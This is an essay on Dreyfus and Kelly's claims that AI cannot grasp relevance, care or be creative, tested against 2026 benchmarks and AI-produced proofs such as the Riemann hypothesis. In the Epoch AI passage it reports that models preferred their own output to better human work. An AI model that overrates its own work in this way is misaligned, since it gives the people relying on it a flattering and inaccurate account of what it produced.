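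Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, which is built around a mechanism called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain attention with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which "it" refers to the class. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, from which it calculates three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key to score how much the second should affect the first. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the values into an updated list for the first token. If "class" scored 2 for "it", "student" scored 0, and no other words counted, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer of the network runs many such calculations side by side, and later layers work on the results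 of earlier ones.

Training fixes how the model computes these weights, but the weights also depend on the input text. The words "U.S. Cities" can therefore count heavily when the clue mentions "its largest airport", and hardly at all when it asks what Rochester was located on. Nobody has to write a rule for this or choose how to divide the clues. A large weight doesn't by itself show that the model has recognised something as important, since it only measures one token's influence on another in one of many parallel calculations. But the whole system can learn to respond to the same feature differently in different settings, which Watson failed to do with categories.

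Such a model could also acquire a sense of relevance from people who do care. Writers mention a jockey's bereavement before a race but leave out what the jockey's cousin does for a living, because only the bereavement matters to their readers. Billions of such choices shape the text from which a model learns. If predicting that text well requires picking up what people find relevant, training will favour a model that does so, whether or not anything matters to the model. The model would not need the human-like body that Dreyfus demanded in 2007, because the people who wrote the text had bodies.

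Kelly and Dreyfus said that Watson "only measures statistical frequencies", and critics say much the same about language models. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. Saying that a model was trained to predict tokens does not fully describe what it does, just as saying that evolution selected an animal for reproducing does not describe what the animal does. They cite an experiment in which a transformer learned to trace chains of assignments in simple computer programs, where, for example, one variable takes its value from a second, which takes its value from a third. The model used shallow shortcuts at first, but eventually learned a general procedure that worked whatever the variables were.

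The same survey reports failures that closely resemble Watson's Toronto error. Models that solved advanced mathematics problems could still give wrong answers when someone altered a familiar trick question, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Small changes that should make no difference sometimes ruined their performance. These errors about relevance are evidence against the idea that training on text had already solved the problem in those models. But people make related errors. They judge an invalid argument more favourably when they believe its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. An occasional bad error therefore doesn't prove that a system has no grasp of relevance, since people make such errors too.

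### Philosophers who grant the skill and deny the caring

Some of Dreyfus's successors have accepted much of this. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) grants that attention can pick out relevant features without the endless regress that defeated Minsky's frames, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve. Shakeri objects that a transformer calculates relevance without caring about it. This objection gives up the claim that relevance and mattering are inseparable, since it grants the machine the first without the second.

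Shakeri discusses evidence that might have supported Kelly and Dreyfus. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has pointed to patients with damage to the front of the brain who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Feelings therefore seem to help people keep decisions manageable. Shakeri replies that a machine can reproduce this function with a learned estimate of future reward, though without the vulnerability that gives human feeling its substance. But if a machine needs only this function to stop deliberating and choose well, the patients are evidence only of how human brains make decisions.

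Shakeri does think the lack of care has practical effects. A hospital program that sorts patients to reduce costs may deny treatment to the expensive ones, and it cannot evaluate whether cost was the right thing to reduce. Shakeri acknowledges that people often pursue bad targets too, but a manager may at least feel that something is wrong. The point holds for a program with a single fixed target. It is less convincing for language models, which developers train to be honest and avoid harm as well as to be helpful, and which can object to an instruction. A model's objection doesn't show that it cares, but it does show that a system need not care in order to question a goal it is given.

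Another attempt to derive a practical limit concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses Heidegger to argue that hallucinations are a structural result of imitating the connections between words without any grounding in a world. This may help explain why models hallucinate at all, but it can't explain why some hallucinate far less than others, since by this account none of them has that grounding.

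In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), Rousse, whose doctoral adviser was Dreyfus, describes today's systems as forms of intelligence that achieve astonishing things while remaining indifferent to what they do and to whether it is worth doing. They are extremely good at finding means to ends that someone else supplies, but offer no guidance on which ends are worth pursuing for their own sake. Rousse keeps only the second half of Haugeland's thought and readily calls these systems intelligent, whereas Kelly and Dreyfus were reluctant to use the word for Watson in 2011.

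Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and argue that it does. Johnson, summarising their article for the University of California, reports that they regard many qualities we associate with human thinking as inessential to general intelligence. They judge machines as we would judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation to expert problem-solving in several fields. Their standard doesn't include caring, so a machine that meets it can't refute someone who thinks caring is part of what intelligence means. But anyone who holds that view has to say what requiring it explains, now that machines do so much without caring.

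Whether a machine could care is a separate question, which a few researchers treat as an engineering problem. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning the reward comes from outside and has no basis in the learning program's own organisation. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes building agents that can fail to persist, so that their own condition and that of others would matter to them. Rousse reports that a friend, Blake Elias, worried about such plans because a machine that could really care might not care about us.

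### What the tests of 2026 measure

Written tests can only partly settle whether machines judge relevance well. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem to language models as a prompt in ordinary language. Whoever writes such a prompt has already done some of the judging by choosing which facts to mention. Watching a model decide for itself which facts matter is more informative.

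ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this. It places a player, human or machine, in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover what matters. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in November. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that computers don't understand relevance at all. But the environments are small artificial worlds, each with a goal that a designer put there for the player to find, and Dreyfus would have said that life outside them has no such designer.

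The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% a year later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A client's brief leaves much unsaid, and a freelancer who misjudges what the client cares about will usually disappoint, so a success is some evidence that the agent can judge what is relevant. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have understood what the client wanted but lacked the skill to produce it.

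The evidence hardest for the optimists to explain comes from the research group Epoch AI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

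Picking out the key findings is very close to what Kelly and Dreyfus meant by seeing "what matters when". The result suggests that this skill is still patchy in open-ended work, even in models that do very well on ARC-AGI-3, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A bored but experienced editor may spot in a minute a main finding that a first-year student misses despite caring passionately about the paper. Practice and knowledge seem to count for at least as much as caring here, and models have been getting better at such work without being given a stake in it.

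All three tests grade only what the system produces. Two systems that produced the same report would get the same mark, even if only one of them cared about its work. Caring could show up in the scores only indirectly, if systems without it kept failing at some kind of task however much they improved at others. Kelly and Dreyfus's argument implies that there is such a barrier, but the rapid gains of 2026 make it harder to say where it would be.

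### Kelly on Claude

Kelly's later remarks rely much less on the claim that machines can't find what is relevant. *Dean Sean Kelly's message for the Winter Newsletter 2025* (Kelly, 2025) describes how he used Anthropic's assistant Claude to learn about Renaissance thought. He asked which texts the philosopher Marsilio Ficino had been translating, and which scholars had written the most highly regarded work on the printer Aldus Manutius. He found Claude pretty good at giving him an overview. Telling the important scholarship from the rest requires a judgement of relevance, which he and Dreyfus had said Watson couldn't make.

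Kelly writes that Claude lacks a human perspective from which to speak and a heart that could aim to "turn or be turned". The phrase goes back to the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who collected stories of defeated warriors begging for their lives. In one story, a warrior pleads that he has a wife and children, and the victor spares him. In another, a warrior makes the same plea in much the same situation, and the victor finds it so pathetic that he kills him. Kelly agrees with Montaigne that there is no algorithm for turning a heart.

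In this example, as in the Toronto error, one feature has opposite effects in two cases that look alike. But Montaigne's warriors had no reliable method either, so the lack of one doesn't separate people from machines. Kelly thinks the difference lies in the heart. In his view, Claude may supply information about how people have been persuaded, but no plea could move it, and it has no view of its own to persuade anyone of. He therefore sees it as a tool that should deepen work in the humanities without replacing it. The message sets no limit on how good the tool could become.

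In the autumn of 2025 Kelly's faculty launched the Public Culture Project, which brings humanists into public debates. In *Dean Sean Kelly's message for the Fall Newsletter 2025* (2025), Kelly listed "What do we care about?" among the basic questions of the humanities. At the project's first event, on 1 October, the MIT researcher Nataliya Kos'myna described a study of 54 students who wrote short essays. A minute after handing them in, 83% of those who had used ChatGPT couldn't quote a line of their own work, compared with 11% of the others, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What will AI mean for humanity?* (2025). The study is small, but it suggests that people may care less about work a machine has done for them, a danger that doesn't depend on what machines lack.

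Kelly and Dreyfus ended their article on Watson with a related fear, that its victory would tempt people to see themselves as inferior versions of computers. Kelly (2026), in *2026 Summer Message from the Dean*, returns to the subject through literary monsters. He recalls that Mary Shelley's Frankenstein was unwilling to care for his creation, and asks what generative AI will disclose about what we aspire to be, or whom we fear we may become. Boles (2026), in *Is there a philosopher in the house?*, reports that when Kelly introduced another of the project's panels in September, he said that such questions belong to "the domain of the human" and call for human judgement.

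The two panellists disagreed about how deep the difference between people and AI is. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, said that people carry their experience through life, whereas a language model starts afresh with every context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. He thought AI would need a longer memory before it could outmatch people. Ken Archer of Microsoft pointed instead to what Heidegger called thrownness, the experience of finding oneself in a world that was already there. Engineers can lengthen a memory, but it is much less clear what they would have to build to give a machine that experience, or how anyone would check that they had succeeded.

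## Kelly's argument that an AI cannot be a creative artist

In 2019, six years before he wrote about Claude, Kelly argued in *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review) that no AI could be a creative artist. He starts from what makes an achievement creative rather than from the body, and he names neither Dreyfus nor Heidegger.

### Schoenberg and the change of standards

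Kelly uses the composer Arnold Schoenberg as an example of radical creativity, by which he means work that changes a community's standards of what is good. In March 1913 a riot broke out at a concert Schoenberg was conducting in Vienna. Schoenberg arranged the twelve notes of the scale by rules that let none of them predominate, and composers now use his techniques in film scores, Broadway musicals and jazz. Kelly thinks Schoenberg changed what people understand music to be. An average composer, such as the operetta composer Oscar Straus, writes music that listeners can judge by the standards they already have.

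Novelty alone isn't enough, since a toddler at a piano may hit a sequence of notes that nobody has played before. Some community must eventually accept the new work as good, though this may take generations. Kelly's argument then runs as follows:

1. A radically creative work changes a community's standards of what is good.
2. People can credit an artist with such a change only if they can interpret the work as expressing a vision of how human life should be. Schoenberg's listeners heard in his music the spare, anti-traditional spirit of modern Vienna.
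3. People who know that a work is merely the output of an algorithm cannot properly interpret it in this way, because an algorithm is not a moral agent.
4. Present AI systems, and any successors that also work by computation, only carry out algorithms.
5. Therefore nobody can properly credit such a system with radical creativity.

Kelly limits his claim mainly to deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and its computational successors. He considers it mythmaking to speculate about an AI whose features nobody can describe. He accepts that a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being would count as human, but notes that people can already make humans by having children. He also grants that his claim depends on the norms people allow to govern their culture. People have attributed genius to lifeless totems before, he says, and may do the same with machines. He thinks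 this would show that people had denigrated themselves, not that machines had surpassed them.

Kelly doesn't mention Dreyfus, but his essay has much in common with Dreyfus's work. Kelly calls Go a "toy domain" because its rules fix what counts as success, much as Dreyfus had distinguished chess from a bet on a horse race. He also says genuine creativity "updates our understanding of the nature of being", which is close to Heidegger's language. In "The Origin of the Work of Art", Heidegger argued that a Greek temple did not depict anything but opened up a world in which things had significance for a people. Kelly gives Schoenberg a similar role, though he doesn't cite Heidegger's essay, so the influence is inferred. The significance Kelly describes is also the uniquely human kind that Dreyfus had set aside in 2007.

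### The monkey at the typewriter

Kelly supports his third premise with the example of a monkey that types out *Othello* by accident. Nobody would call the monkey a great playwright, however good the play. But nothing about the monkey made *Othello* more likely than any other string of letters, and its next page would almost certainly be gibberish. A program trained on Bach's chorales can produce one convincing chorale after another, because its training makes them likely. Kelly rules out both the "arbitrary act" and "algorithmic formalism", but the monkey example supports ruling out only the first.

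So Kelly has to rely on the claim that algorithms are not moral agents. This claim conflicts with computationalism, the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computations. A computationalist would reply that people are moral agents whose brains carry out algorithms, so knowing that a work came from an algorithm can't by itself prevent anyone from finding a vision in it. Kelly may well be right to reject computationalism, but he offers very little argument against it. Dreyfus's best argument, about relevance, doesn't help him here, because it concerns what programs can do and not whether they are moral agents.

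Kelly also says that an artist need not consciously respond to what society needs, as long as others can interpret the work as a response. This makes his position less mysterious, but harder to defend against someone who thinks only the audience's experience matters. According to Chiodo's *What AI "art" can teach us about art* (2024), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds that a machine does what artists are supposed to do if people experience it as revealing something hidden. Margaret Boden's version of the Turing test is even less demanding. A program passes if people who look at or listen to its work for about five minutes either cannot tell it from a human's or find as much aesthetic value in it.

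Chiodo objects that by Boden's standard a perfect copy of a Picasso would be art just as the original is. Chiodo thinks the process by which someone makes sense of the world in making the work also matters. This is a good objection to Boden's test, but it has less force against Coeckelbergh, because a copy of a Picasso reveals nothing beyond what the original did, whereas a new work by a machine might reveal something new.

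Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, is closer to Kelly. He argues that art connects its audience with another mind, and that a human artist, unlike an AI, stakes something on each decision. He separates this from the question of quality by imagining a test in which moderately expert judges rank an AI's imitations of Agatha Christie, Vivaldi and Titian against genuine works. He expects the imitations to do no better or worse.

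Such a result would not trouble Kelly, who already accepts that a machine might write music that some experts prefer to Bach's. His premise is about people who know where the music came from. To test it, an experimenter would have to play the same new piece to two groups, tell only one of them that an AI had composed it, and ask both what vision of life they heard in it. If the informed listeners heard none, the result would not show that they were right to let the label affect what they heard. If they did hear one, Kelly could say they were mistaken. The experiment could show which norms people have, but not which norms they ought to have.

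### Changing standards without being an artist

AlphaGo, the deep-learning program that beat the world's best Go players, showed experts that opening moves they had long considered poor could win. Kelly agrees that the program is creative "in some important sense". But he points out that a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins. AlphaGo changed players' ideas of a good opening without changing that final standard, and art has no final standard of this kind.

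This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't change artistic standards. Photography changed what people wanted from painters, though nobody credits the camera with a vision. Kelly himself says that engineers could easily build a program that rewrites its own rules of composition and makes music as different from today's as Schoenberg's was from his contemporaries'. If some composers liked the result and borrowed from it, and forty years later it was common in film scores, the program would have helped to change the standards for judging music, whether or not anyone called it an artist.

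Kelly writes that a machine cannot "bring about changes in our standards". If he means that no machine could cause such a change, he gives no reason to believe it. If he means that people could not properly credit the machine with the change, the claim follows from his premises, but it sets no limit on the music that machines might make or on its influence.

Kelly's argument is stronger when he compares existing AI tools to instruments. The singer Taryn Southern released an album whose melodies and chords came from an algorithm, but she wrote the lyrics and kept adjusting the algorithm until she liked the results. People also directed the program that produced *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold for $432,500 in 2018. Chiodo reports that the French collective Obvious chose the theme, selected 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth to the nineteenth centuries as training data, and tuned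 the program. The program then shaped the image, a step Chiodo considers essential to art. It was therefore a less passive instrument than a trumpet, but people still decided what the picture was for.

### The dilemma about proofs

Mathematics looks like a harder case for Kelly, because a theorem is true or false whatever vision of life anyone has. He is arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expect machines to surpass people massively in every domain. Kelly imagines a self-reliant machine that settles an important open problem. If experts can follow its proof, they might well call the machine a creative mathematician, but it has not surpassed them so far that they can't understand what it is doing. If they can't follow it, Kelly says, it is not a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone. Either way, the machine has not massively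 surpassed human creativity.

Kelly says that both opponents take superhuman achievement to be ordinary human achievement at greater speed. This reads Bostrom too narrowly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from a collective kind, in which many minds work together, and a "quality" kind, which is vastly smarter and not merely faster. Kelly's point that Schoenberg was not a faster Strauss therefore does not answer Bostrom's main worry. However, the dilemma doesn't depend on this reading, and AI has since produced proofs that test both sides of it.

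### A proof that people can read

In December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator moves its points in a linear way without stretching lengths beyond a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

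The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) records that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, and that three independent proof-checking programs accepted a formal version. The result is very close to the clever, readable proof that Kelly imagined.

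But it doesn't follow that the people who read it are Claude's equals in creativity. A schoolchild can follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but few would have thought of it. Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one, and specialists had looked for this answer for decades. Readability also doesn't limit how much a machine can do. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A mathematician who produced hundreds of new results at once would have far surpassed any colleague, even if the colleagues could read every one.

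Kelly has a better reply. He compares a machine that solves old problems to a virtuoso, who is fluent in an existing idiom, and contrasts it with Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck, who persuaded other mathematicians to reason in new ways. On this view, a five-page counterexample would be impressive but nothing like what Schoenberg did. That may be a fair description of the invariant subspace paper. But Kelly must then accept that machines may far surpass people at solving problems and deny only that they reshape the subject, which is a much smaller claim than the one he set out to defend.

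### A proof that nobody understands

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the inputs at which a function built from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all of these inputs except −2, −4, −6 and so on lie on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. If it is true, the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is never much bigger than √x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones, and it had no accompanying paper.

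The next day, the maintainers of the Lean language and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understood the proof but that he was more confident in it than in any other he had encountered.

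Kelly had said that a proof is valid only if independent experts can understand and endorse it, and that the community would refuse to endorse one it couldn't understand. In this case, experts endorsed a proof they didn't understand. He had relied on the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked thousands of cases, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that people who can't verify such a proof are trusting a process that might contain errors.

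Formal proof has largely answered that objection. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it breaks an argument down to the basic rules of logic, and that mathematicians have since formalised the four-colour theorem itself. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Experts still have to understand what the formal statement means and why the checkers are reliable, but not why the theorem is true.

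The Riemann proof is a weaker example of an incomprehensible machine proof than it first appears, because Claude did not work alone and the argument is partly understood. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in an area of mathematics where he admits to little mastery. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the proof, which Novaknown summarises. The proof sets upper and lower bounds on one enormous quantity without calculating it. Repeating a certain construction m times brings a gain proportional to m and a loss proportional to m². To keep the loss within bounds, m can be at most about √x, which is where the exponent 1/2 in the hypothesis comes from.

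Alpöge also caused some of the obscurity himself. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the proof long. The real figure is about 60,000 pages, and he suspects that most of them are unnecessary. The length is therefore poor evidence that people can't understand the ideas. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, and puts this one last. If understanding comes in degrees, a proof can be correct and count as an achievement before anyone has digested it, and Kelly's two options no longer cover all the cases.

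### What the medallists want from mathematics

Kelly's argument also concerned value. He warned in 2019 that accepting machine proofs people couldn't understand would reduce one of the highest forms of creativity to "a single bit of information: yes or no". Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a similar warning on 11 September 2026. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 第一财经, they called solving problems a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding, and feared that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy the soil in which ideas grow.

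Tao (2026), one of the 25, had given an example the week before. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous problem is whether their solutions can break down. Tao wrote that the answer would make little practical difference to weather forecasting, and that an AI solution might contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem.

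The medallists agree with Kelly about what mathematics is for, but not about what a proof is. They accept that AI has solved important open problems, but complain that a correct solution can still fail to give mathematicians what they wanted from it. Their position is better than Kelly's because it explains why an unreadable proof is disappointing without denying that it is a proof.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes even this much. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed repeatedly. People wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but it takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Kelly could answer that somebody understood each part. But then his standard would apply to a community whose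 members rely on one another, and he would have to explain why they may trust a colleague whose work they can't follow but not a proof-checking program whose workings they know.

Formal checkers also make mathematics look more like Go than Kelly supposed. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. A checker gives a machine a fixed measure of success once someone has stated a theorem. But it doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving or a definition will be fruitful, and on those questions Kelly's comparison with music still seems right.

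In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as new proofs. Kelly's example of Einstein fits this proposal. Others had written down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, but he gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could convey it. Yet M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at the rest of mathematics.

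Kelly considers a machine that could persuade physicists as well as Einstein did. He says people would then have to accept its proposals as aiming to communicate their own validity, and would have to grant the machine the dignity and moral worth of a human being, as in the story of Pinocchio. But someone might learn from a model's explanation why a theorem is true and still be undecided about whether the model was aiming at anything. Good explanations would show that a machine can pass on understanding, but they wouldn't settle the question of its moral worth.
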